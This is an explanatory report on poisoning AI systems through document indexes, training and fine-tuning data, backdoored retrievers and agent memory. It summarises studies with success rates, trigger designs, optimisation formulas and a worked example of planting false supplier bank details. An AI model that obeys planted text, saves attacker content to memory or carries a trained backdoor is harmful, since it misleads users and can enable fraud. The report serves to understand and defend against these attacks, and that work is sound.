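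Access is the largest obstacle that the benchmarks leave out. The experimenters could add whatever they liked, and Lu and colleagues say they did not examine whether any real deployment would allow this. A company may let only a few people edit its policies, or hide a customer's ticket from employees who have no reason to see it. Its documents may also carry dates, authors and version numbers that a good system could use to prefer the official policy. The Wikipedia passages in these tests included little such information.

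The test questions are narrower than much office work because researchers prefer short factual answers that a computer can score. Korn found that questions with very short answers, typically around 15 characters, tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, while longer answers in several parts more often survived. A hotel limit or a supplier's bank account number is one of these short answers. The experiments did not measure how often an attack succeeds in changing something like a summary of a contract negotiation.

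## How this differs from poisoning training data

If an attacker poisons the corpus by planting a fake travel policy, an administrator can delete it from the index, and the assistant goes back to answering from the real one. In training-time poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the data a model learns from, which changes the model's weights. Deleting a document from the index does not undo that change.

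### From planted text to changed weights

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. For each batch of text, a training program compares the model's prediction at each position with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more likely.

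To poison training data, an attacker has to get text into what the developer collects. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, describes two ways to do this: buying an expired web domain that a published dataset still points to, and editing a crowd-sourced site just before it is copied. It cites an estimate that an attacker could have bought 0.01% of either of two large web datasets for $60. Each planted document that gets through the developer's filters then shifts the model's weights slightly when it appears in a training batch.

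The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The planted documents show the trigger followed by the behaviour, and the model learns to connect them. Ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger, so they don't reveal the backdoor.

Fine-tuning continues training a model that can already write, using a much smaller set of examples, usually questions with the desired answers. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and companies use it to adapt that assistant to their own work. To poison this stage, an attacker needs write access to the examples, which a contractor who helps prepare them might have.

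### About 250 documents at every size tested

Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the share of the data that the attacker controlled, and one earlier experiment assumed 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share soon becomes more than an attacker could realistically control. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

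In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

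Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

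Souly and colleagues got similar results with a backdoor that switched a half-trained model from English to German, and with one added during fine-tuning. For the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The same was true for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

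The figure of 250 documents applies only to the gibberish backdoor. Gibberish is a crude behaviour, since any random tokens will do, and Anthropic itself says, in a line Vectra AI quotes, that this backdoor is "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models". The harmful compliance came from fine-tuning, where the attacker's examples were in the last round of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives a commercial model's later safety training, but continued training on clean text did weaken their language-switching backdoor. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in one specific situation, would need more documents.

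The attacker in the hotel example wants something closer to planting a false belief than a backdoor. A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* is better evidence for this case. It replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. According to Vectra AI, the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter models gave 7.2% more harmful completions than unpoisoned ones but did just as well on standard benchmarks. That is a small shift across a whole subject, whereas PoisonedRAG usually produced the specific answer the attacker had chosen.

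### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean training examples made the poisoning work. This is surprising because one would expect clean examples to dilute poisoned ones or, as in the 250-document study, to make little difference.

In their main experiment, they told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those examples, and it never answered in German, even to Michael.

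After 100,000 number lists that an uninstructed copy had written for users with other names were added, the newly trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Extra training time doesn't explain the change, because training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps still produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples settle an ambiguity. In the poisoned set, every example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so either could account for the traces of the German instruction. Training tends to attribute them to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary chat question contains no number task. The clean set has the same task without the traces, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their simple statistical model puts the share of the trait that the name Michael brings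 out at

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=1/(1+0.3+30)=0.03$. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples gives $L=1/(1+0.3+0.015)=0.76$. Since the researchers picked the constants for illustration, the closeness to 72% is no proof that the explanation is right.

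The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming a test, each with an instruction to do so. When the model was given that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. The share rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training set.

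This effect was limited in the German experiment. The model needed about 500 poisoned examples regardless of how much clean data it had, and it produced no German when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists. The language models were small (4 and 8 billion parameters), and the team did not test pretraining. Earlier studies found that clean data can weaken poison, so the direction of clean data's effect probably depends on the set-up.

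Even so, the finding gives companies less reason to rely on testing a purchased fine-tuning dataset by itself. A company might train a test model on the dataset, find nothing wrong, and then mix the dataset with thousands of similar examples of its own. Those examples could provide the contrast that was missing from the test. Testing the model trained on the full mixture is safer, though a tester who doesn't know the trigger may still miss the backdoor.

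### The two kinds of poisoning compared

The table separates pretraining from fine-tuning because the attacker's access and the company's remedies differ.

| Point | Poisoned pretraining | Poisoned fine-tuning | Corpus poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The model's weights | Passages in the index |
| Access the attacker needs | Web pages that a developer collects | The examples a company or its contractor prepares | Any channel that feeds the index |
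| Texts needed in experiments | About 250 for the gibberish backdoor | From 100 to several hundred, depending on the behaviour | One to five per target question |
| Delay before effect | Until the developer trains and releases a model, often many months | Until the next fine-tuning run | Until the next import, often within a day |
| Questions affected | Those with the trigger or on the subject, for every customer of the model | Those with the trigger or on the subject, for users of that fine-tuned model | Those for which the retriever returns the planted passage |
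| Tracing the source | Hard, and usually impossible for the customer | Possible if the company kept the examples and their origin | Easy if the system records which passages it retrieved |
| Removal | Retrain, or train further with an uncertain result | Fine-tune the original model again without the bad examples | Delete the passage and re-index |

The two attacks achieve different things, so the numbers of texts they need are not directly comparable. The 250 documents produced one behaviour that the trigger could set off in any prompt. A planted passage changes the answer to one question and close rewordings of it, so an attacker with 100 target questions would need at least 100 passages.

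The index's clearest advantage is that poisoning is easier to trace. A RAG system can store the retrieved passages with every answer, so an administrator can look up which document gave the wrong hotel limit. A model's weights don't record which training examples led to an answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes poison forensics, a technique that traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. It requires the training data, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

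Finding the poison before training is also difficult. According to NIST, filters that look for unusual training examples work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and 250 documents out of many millions is a tiny share. NIST also cites a result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data.

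Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Vectra AI cites a 2024 experiment in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning and through training on examples meant to expose them. In some cases, training on those examples made the model better at hiding the behaviour.

### A false bank account, planted three ways

Suppose a company buys pumps from a firm called Halden, and an attacker wants the company's AI assistant to give the accounts department the wrong bank details for Halden.

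In pretraining, the attacker might publish 250 web pages that name the false account as Halden's. A developer's crawler has to collect the pages, the developer's filters have to keep them, and the attacker has to wait for the next model. Even then, the 250-document study gives little reason to expect success. Any gibberish output counted as success in that study, whereas a bank account number is useless unless every digit is right. The assistant will also normally fetch Halden's record from the index, so the model will have the true number when it answers. The attack is most likely to work when the search finds nothing and the model answers from what it learned in training.

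**In fine-tuning**, the attacker could work for a contractor that prepares 20,000 past payment queries as examples. Changing 300 that mention Halden would teach the model to give the false account whenever that name appears, possibly even when the record it is given shows otherwise. The supplier's name is the trigger, and the 19,700 unaltered examples about other suppliers resemble the matching clean data that Clarke and colleagues found most effective. Nobody has tested this exact case. A spot check on other suppliers would probably find nothing, and the company might not learn of the problem until Halden asks why it hasn't been paid.

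An attacker can poison the index with one document. An email announcing new bank details for a supplier, Halden, arrives, an import job files it with Halden's correspondence, and the retriever returns it the next time a clerk asks for Halden's account. If the email says that the old account has closed, it also makes the genuine record look outdated, as CorruptRAG's texts do. Answers about other suppliers stay correct. To undo the attack, an administrator must delete the email and its embedding from the index, as well as the original from its mailbox or folder, or the next import will bring it back.

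The index is by far the easiest of the three to poison for this aim. Training-time poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to reach many companies at once or to cause a behaviour that doesn't depend on what the retriever finds.

### Why a check on one does not protect the other

A company that tests a model before buying it is testing the weights. The Halden email doesn't exist yet at that point, and it works without any change to the weights. Corpus poisoning relies on the model answering from the passages it receives, which is what the company bought it to do. A better model may handle conflicting passages more carefully, but tests done before the purchase don't check documents that arrive afterward.

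Conversely, a clean index does not fix a poisoned model, because the backdoor is in the weights. The trigger can arrive in the user's question or in a legitimate document. In the fine-tuning example, the trigger is Halden's name, which appears in every genuine Halden invoice. Accurate passages may well correct a false fact from pretraining, because the model can read the right number, but they don't help against a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish or comply with a harmful request.

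### Cases between the two

Besides the language model, an attacker can poison the embedding model in a RAG system's retriever. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to return planted passages for questions containing a trigger, without changing the language model. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a ready-made retrieval component and its document store on a public platform for others to download.

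The attacker first chooses triggers. These can be rare strings such as "cf", which only the attacker is likely to type, or everyday phrases such as "Can you tell me", which innocent users will type by accident. Another language model then writes passages that support the false answers. Finally, the attacker trains the retriever on normal questions with their correct passages, and on triggered questions with the planted ones. For a batch of $M$ triggered questions, the training lowers

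$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(q_i,t_i)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(s(q_i,d_j)/\alpha\big)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, $q_i$ is a question containing the trigger, $t_i$ is its planted passage, and $d_1,\dots,d_K$ are unrelated passages drawn at random. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the formula separates high scores from low ones. Lowering $\mathcal{L}$ moves the triggered question closer to the planted passage and away from the unrelated ones. Developers train ordinary retrievers the same way, but with unpoisoned pairs of questions and passages.

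With attacker-chosen triggers on Natural Questions, each of four open models gave the false answer as an exact match on 76.5% to 90% of questions. With a clean retriever, three of them gave it at most 5% of the time. The fourth, ChatGLM, gave it 57% of the time, so its 83.5% under attack is weaker evidence of the attack's effect.

TrojanRAG is harder to clean up than ordinary corpus poisoning. Deleting the planted passages stops the current false answers, but the retriever still has the learned shortcut, and the attacker can plant new passages that use it. Replacing the retriever means computing a new embedding for every document, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

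Researchers don't agree on where such attacks belong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, exclude attacks that work through a model's weights alone, but include a compromised retriever if the attack depends on outside documents. They classify TrojanRAG as manipulation of retrieval results but a similar attack, *Backdoored Retrievers*, as knowledge poisoning, even though it also plants its trigger while fine-tuning the retriever. A third attack in the survey, *Your RAG is Unfair*, backdoors a reusable embedding model so that the systems built on it produce demographic bias.

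Poison can also move from the index into the model's weights. Suppose 20 clerks a month ask for Halden's account number while the false email is in the index, and the company later fine-tunes its model on a year of logged questions and answers. That one email then produces 240 training examples. If each example includes the retrieved passage, the model mostly learns to copy from passages. If the company trains on the questions and answers alone, the model can only reproduce the false number by storing it in its weights, and deleting the email afterwards won't remove it from there.

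None of the experiments above followed this whole chain, but attackers have exploited systems that update continuously from what users send them. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; Google's Gmail spam filter, to which attackers sent millions of emails; and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. A company that fine-tunes on its logs could limit the damage by recording which documents the system retrieved for each answer. If it later finds a planted document, it can remove every training example that relied on it.

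### How NIST and OWASP draw the line

The latest edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, March 2025) is the US government's reference list of attacks on AI. According to its chapter on predictive AI, which covers systems such as spam filters, poisoning requires control over the training process and is therefore hard to carry out in the real world. That description fits training-time poisoning, but not an attack in which an outsider emails a document into an index.

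The security community OWASP has two separate but overlapping entries on data poisoning in its top ten risks for applications built on language models. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data", and every document in an index is embedded too. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* also lists data poisoning. In its RAG example, which works like the supplier's brochure, a hidden instruction in a résumé gets the applicant recommended.

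OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its top 10 risks for LLM applications in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, data and model poisoning moved from fourth place to fifth and now includes the subversion of fine-tuning, while vector and embedding weaknesses moved from eighth to ninth and kept the same scope. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, says the vector and embedding entry covers the technology beneath RAG, AI memory and semantic search, including attacks that poison retrieval results. A case like TrojanRAG could fall under both entries and under supply chain risks.

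The lower rankings are weak evidence that either risk has shrunk. Invicti reports that a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the score, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases made up the rest. Such databases mainly record flaws in software products, so they probably wouldn't include a false bank notice in one company's private index.

The July 2026 version of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has separate entries for training data poisoning, RAG poisoning and the poisoning of an agent's context, according to Vectra AI. The catalogue rates the first as "realized" and the other two as "demonstrated".

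To counter data and model poisoning, OWASP advises companies to keep information from users in a vector database, where they can correct it without retraining the model. But the assistant searches this database for its answers, so a single false entry can take effect immediately.

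## How outside text gets written into an agent's memory

An agent writes its own persistent memory and can save text from anything it reads, so an attacker has more ways into memory than into a fixed document index. A false travel policy reaches the index only through a channel that somebody connected to it, such as a shared folder or the import of support tickets. To get text into memory, the attacker doesn't need edit rights and only has to get the agent to read the text once. For example, if a clerk asks the agent to summarise a brochure from Halden, the pump supplier, the agent can save a sentence from it as a note, even if nobody would have filed the brochure in the index.

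Unlike an import program, which copies a document, an agent saves its own version of what it read. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that compares poisoning across memory systems, describes how this can turn an untrusted observation into a stored preference, summary or procedure. In its example, an instruction in one email becomes a user preference that the agent applies to every later invoice. By then the email has left the context window, and the stored preference doesn't refer to it.

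| Point | Fixed document index | Persistent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes to it | People and scheduled imports | The agent |
| What can get in | Documents from connected sources | Anything the agent reads in a session, and what it infers from that |
| What the attacker needs | A channel that feeds the index | A text that the agent reads once |
| Form of the stored text | Mostly the original wording | A note in the agent's words |
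| Record of the source | Usually a file name or link | Often none |
| How the text comes back | As a passage from a document | As something the agent already knows |

Memory systems also discard far more than an index does. An index keeps every passage of an imported document, while an agent may keep one line from an hour's work, or nothing. Memory is therefore not necessarily easier to poison just because outside text has more ways to enter it. Researchers have measured write rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the attack, the model and the memory system.

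### Four ways a note gets written

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort memory writes into four channels by what triggers them and what determines their content.

The most direct way to write to an agent's memory is an explicit instruction. When a user tells the agent to remember that they fly from Leeds, the instruction both triggers the write and sets its content. As with prompt injection in general, the same instruction on a web page can trigger the same write. In a slower variant, a document contains an instruction to save something once the user has answered "yes" or "sure". The agent asks an ordinary follow-up question and saves the note when the user agrees.

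The second channel is the agent's own standing policy on what to save. In many agents, the system prompt (the developer's instructions that accompany every session) tells the agent to save whatever is relevant or important. Any text the agent reads can then trigger a write if the model judges that it fits the policy, even if the text contains no instruction to save it. Dash and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as an example of an agent with a policy this vague. A false statement that looks useful fits such a policy as well as a true one does. The model may also fail to distinguish the user's words from other text.

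Compaction can also write to memory when the context window fills up or the session ends. The saved content depends on the compaction prompt and the model's summary. These prompts typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An attacker can exploit this by repeating a claim in several forms, since the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. The attacker can also make a document long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the window.

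Finally, some agents turn a finished task into a skill, a saved procedure that they follow when a similar task comes up. A new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user can prompt the agent to do this. The agent decides whether to save a skill and which steps to include. If one of the steps came from an attacker's file, the agent saves it with the rest, without any prior check. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, also revises its skills after using them. It treats every step that ran without an error as sound, so a harmful step that causes no errors can become more firmly established with each use. Dash and colleagues infer this effect from Hermes's design, but their experiment has only one follow-up session, which is too few to show it.

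The same text can reach memory through different channels in different sessions. For example, if a user asks the agent to save a task as a skill, that counts as an explicit instruction because the agent did not decide on the write itself.

### Strong and weak signals

Dash and colleagues also distinguish attacks by whether the planted text contains a pattern that a filter could spot. Strong-signal text contains such a pattern. For example, a page on a travel site might include an instruction for AI assistants to remember, for future sessions, that the user prefers aisle seats. The words "remember" and "for future sessions" are unusual in a page about flights, so a filter could look for them.

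A weak-signal text contains no such pattern. For example, a delivery note might include the false claim that the company's standard carrier is Nordpost. The agent may save this as a fact about the company, which is what the user would want if it were true. A filter can't distinguish the false claim from a true one without a record of which carrier the company uses. Other weak-signal texts imitate the agent's own records. They describe a supposedly successful task in the format the agent uses for its experience memory, so that the agent later repeats the steps.

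The two categories can overlap. Dash and colleagues class repeating a claim before compaction as a strong-signal attack, but they also wrote versions where each repetition blends into the surrounding prose.

### Write success on OpenClaw and Hermes

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases, to measure these attacks. Each case gives the agent an ordinary task, such as handling email or reading a file, and includes an attacker's text in the material. After the session, a separate language model checks whether the agent's memory contains an entry with the same effect as the one the attacker wanted. MPBench's attack success rate is the share of cases in which the model finds such an entry. It does not measure whether the agent later acts on the entry.

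Both agents ran on the same model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, with their default prompts and memory settings.

| Attack | Signal | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | Strong | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| Repeated claim before compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| False fact | Weak | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| False record of a past task | Weak | 31.67% | 73.33% |
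| Step planted in a new skill | Weak | Not applicable | 58.33% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 66.67% |

OpenClaw does not create skills by itself, so its average covers five attacks and Hermes's covers six. Comparing only the five shared attacks, where Hermes averages 68.33%, widens the gap slightly.

Because both agents use the same model, the gap must come from their design. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, less than a page of text. The policy matters most for weak-signal attacks. On OpenClaw, strong-signal attacks average 44% and weak-signal attacks 20%, while on Hermes they average 68% and 65%. An agent that saves nearly everything that looks useful will save a false fact almost as readily as it follows a planted command. *MemoryDojo* also found that poisoning success varies substantially between memory systems.

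Oddly, explicit commands, the most blatant attack, did worse on OpenClaw (18.25%) than a false record of a past task. The version that waits for the user's "yes" did best, probably because the user's reply makes the memory write look authorised.

The test's design could have raised or lowered these percentages. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers pasted the attacker's text next to the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted data. A real agent would fetch the text with a tool and might have no such warning. A language model wrote the attacks from templates, and nobody tuned them against the two agents. On the other hand, the test guaranteed that the agent would read the attacker's text, which a real attacker can't do.

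### One reusable template against six models

Tuning makes a large difference. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, searched for a template that would get many different false memories saved from many different documents. If $d$ is an ordinary document, $m$ the false memory, $q$ the user's request and $\mathcal{M}$ the existing memory, they wanted a template $P$ for which

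$$m\in W\big(q,\;d\oplus P(m),\;\mathcal{M}\big)$$

holds as often as possible. Here $W$ stands for whatever writes to memory, and $\oplus$ means adding the template, filled in with $m$, to the document. One language model proposed templates, and another reviewed the failures and suggested why the assistant had not saved the memory. The researchers kept the templates that worked best and chose the final one by its success on assistants that the search had not used.

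The test used 700 pairs, each combining a document with an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court filings and program code. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change how the assistant responds to the user, for instance by saving a memory that the user prefers a certain brand. In the other 200, it was to change what an agent does, such as where it sends exported files. A write counted as successful only if the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

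The six models, all current in May 2026, ran in two setups. In the tool-based setup, the model saves memories itself. In the other, a separate and usually cheaper model, called an external memory manager, reviews the exchange afterwards and decides what to save.

| Model | Behaviour goals, tool-based | Behaviour goals, external manager | Agent actions, tool-based | Agent actions, external manager |
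|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

For comparison, an older attack that hides the false memory in a made-up user review succeeded against GPT-5.5 for 4.2% of the behaviour goals in the tool-based arrangement. A low write rate for one attack is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist other attacks.

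The external manager lowered the rate in every row. In this experiment, it received only the user's request and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the attack had to get into the reply before the manager could save any of it. In a smaller test of different managers, with 70 documents, the write rate across all six assistants was 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the default. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the choice of manager affects the write rate more than the choice of assistant. That holds for five of the six assistants but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate stayed at or below 20% with every manager.

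#### Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved so little

When Claude saved nothing, it openly refused in 42% of cases for behaviour goals and 61% for agent actions. The other models mostly answered the user's question and ignored the planted text. Some of Claude's resistance seems to be to the memories' content rather than their source. When the researchers, acting as the user, directly asked the models to save the attackers' goals, Claude saved 93% of the behaviour goals but only 56.5% of the agent actions.

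Part of the difference between models comes from the surrounding software, so the table is partly a comparison of products. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each provider's product, using published copies of its system prompt and its way of presenting uploaded files. The prompt they used for Claude includes a warning that saved memories may be malicious. GPT-5.5's write rate dropped when they ran it in the setups for Claude and Gemini, but Claude still resisted most agent actions in more permissive setups.

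#### The live tests

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the real web products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The 25 attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory, so Claude's result shows that laboratory successes carry over to the live product, but doesn't measure how often it saves what attackers send. If attacks that failed in the laboratory also fail on the live product, Claude's overall rate would be roughly 60% for behaviour goals and 6% for agent actions.

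The higher figure, 24 out of 25, is closer to the right number for a patient attacker. Anyone can open an account, test documents on it and send the victim only those that worked.

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread with other models. Its 486 test cases cover an agent's memory, its files and the data in its connected applications. On average, the agent stored the attacker's content in 77.4% of attempts, but rates ranged from 37% for GLM-5.1 in an online shop to 99% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in a finance setting. In 71% of the cases where the content was not stored, the agent openly refused.

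### How much access the attacker needs

The first attacks on agent memory assumed much more access than the ability to send the victim a document. AgentPoison, published in 2024, requires an attacker who can already write to the agent's memory or knowledge base. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attacker plants false examples of completed tasks and optimises a trigger phrase so that questions containing it retrieve those examples, without fine-tuning the model. Someone with that much access to a company's database could probably do worse things, so AgentPoison is limited evidence of what ordinary outsiders can do.

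MINJA, a 2025 attack, does not require access to the database. The attacker is an ordinary user who only asks questions of an agent whose memory all users share. To make the agent send Halden's orders to another supplier, for example, the attacker asks a normal question about Halden and adds a prompt that leads the agent to reason that the other supplier now handles those orders. The agent saves the exchange as an example of its work. The attacker repeats this, shortening the added prompt each time, until the agent produces the false reasoning in response to an innocent-looking question. When a colleague later asks about Halden, the agent may retrieve the record.

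Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned* reports that, under idealised conditions, MINJA had success rates of over 95% for getting records into memory and 70% for the whole attack. It also cites a January 2026 paper by Sunil and colleagues, which found that the attack is much less effective when the store already contains legitimate memories.

#### When the memory system rewrites what it stores

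A second problem with the early attacks is that they are designed for agents that save the attacker's text word for word. Many memory systems instead pick out what seems important and rephrase it. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against plain RAG storage, which keeps everything, and against three selective systems: A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. They used a personal, a medical and a financial agent, each with 2,000 genuine memories. The table gives the share of attempts in which all of the attacker's content was stored, as a range across the three agents.

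| Storage | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG storage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A-Mem | 12–87% | 44–72% | 98–100% |
| LangMem | 46–79% | 27–98% | 91–100% |
| Mem0 | 1–57% | 17–53% | 94–98% |

Few of the entries that the older attacks stored changed an answer. Across the three selective systems, AgentPoison changed the answers to between 0% and 31% of the target questions, and MINJA to between 1% and 26%. AgentPoison was at a disadvantage because it assumes database access, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to work through conversation instead. Even so, a system that rewrites its notes evidently stops much of the poisoned text, although nobody designed it to do so.

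The older attacks fail for three reasons. The memory system may drop the trigger phrase because it looks like noise. It may save the trigger and the false content as two separate notes, so retrieving one doesn't retrieve the other. It may also reword the trigger so that it no longer matches.

MemPoison, Wang and colleagues' own attack, has an answer to each. It joins the trigger and the false content in one sentence where each needs the other. In a harmless version, the trigger could be an invented place name, and the sentence would state that the user always books the Hotel Linden when passing through that place. A summary that left out the place would change the meaning. The attack also makes the trigger look like a name, since language models tend to copy names exactly when they rephrase. A program searches for a trigger with a low value of

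$$-\frac{1}{BL}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p_{ij}$$

where $L$ is the trigger's length in tokens and $B$ is the number of sample texts that the program joins it to. A separate model that recognises names supplies $p_{ij}$, the probability that token $j$ of the trigger belongs to a name of the chosen type, such as a place, when the trigger stands in a sentence with sample text $i$. Two further terms push texts with the trigger close to one another and away from ordinary notes, so that questions containing the trigger find the false note and other questions rarely do.

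The joining sentence matters most. Without it, the share of complete entries in Mem0 fell from 94–98% to 49–58%, and the attack changed no answers. Without the search for name-like triggers, the share was 82–92%.

The MemPoison attack needs only a conversation with the agent or a document that the agent reads, but someone must later use the trigger, which the attacker can hide in another document for the agent to read. This attack is separate from a July benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), that compares poisoning across memory systems and ten model families.

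#### The model that does the writing

Wang and colleagues also tried their attack on Hermes with seven models, presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The content reached memory every time with four models, 88% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 83% with GPT-5.4 and 20% with Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier test, where a separate system wrote the memories and Claude only answered questions, the figure for Claude was 92%. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training helps more when a model decides what to save than when it answers from memories saved by another component. The harmful medical content may explain some of the difference, because a model is more likely to refuse it than an invented travel preference.

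Pulipaka and colleagues, by contrast, found that little planted text reached memory with Claude Sonnet 4.6, even when an external manager did the writing, but their manager received different material from Wang's. Pulipaka's manager depended on Claude's reply, which usually left out the planted text. In Wang's set-up, the attacker spoke to the agent directly, so the memory system received the attacker's words whatever Claude answered.

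#### Outside content alone

The attacker in MPBench and *Hidden in Memory* has the least access of all. This attacker has no account on the victim's system, can't read or edit the memory, and takes no part in any conversation. They can only put text where the agent may read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. A supplier, a customer or a stranger with the company's email address is in this position. To find a good template, the attacker has to practice on similar assistants, but anyone can buy most of them.

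### Memory that a whole team shares

If an agent keeps a separate memory for each employee, one poisoned note affects only one person. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that private memory limits an attack's scale, whereas a shared store or a summariser that serves many agents can spread the same false note to all of them.

Companies have begun to use agents of this kind. Wang and colleagues describe Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, in which one agent serves everyone in a channel and builds lasting context from the conversation. A message from any member, or from anyone who has taken over a member's account, could influence the answers others get. Wang and colleagues also point to medical assistants such as Microsoft's Nuance DAX Copilot, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a record that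 other staff later use.

Sharing also gives outside text more chances to get in. If the chance of a write is $p$ each time somebody has the agent read a planted document, the chance of at least one write in $n$ readings is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A low write rate is less reassuring when a whole department adds to the same memory. If 20 colleagues each have the agent read a different planted document, and each document succeeds at Claude Sonnet 4.6's 6.5% rate for agent actions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 74%. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. It is too pessimistic if the documents resemble each other, because the agent would probably refuse most of them for the same reason.

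There is little research on poisoning memory that a team shares. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory from their study because it gives the attacker more power than they wanted to assume. Wang and colleagues use team agents to explain why their attack is realistic, but they test single agents, not a channel with many people in it. Team members might notice a wrong note and correct it, or they might trust it more because it seems to come from the team. Neither study measured which happens more often.

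### Separate threat or stored prompt injection

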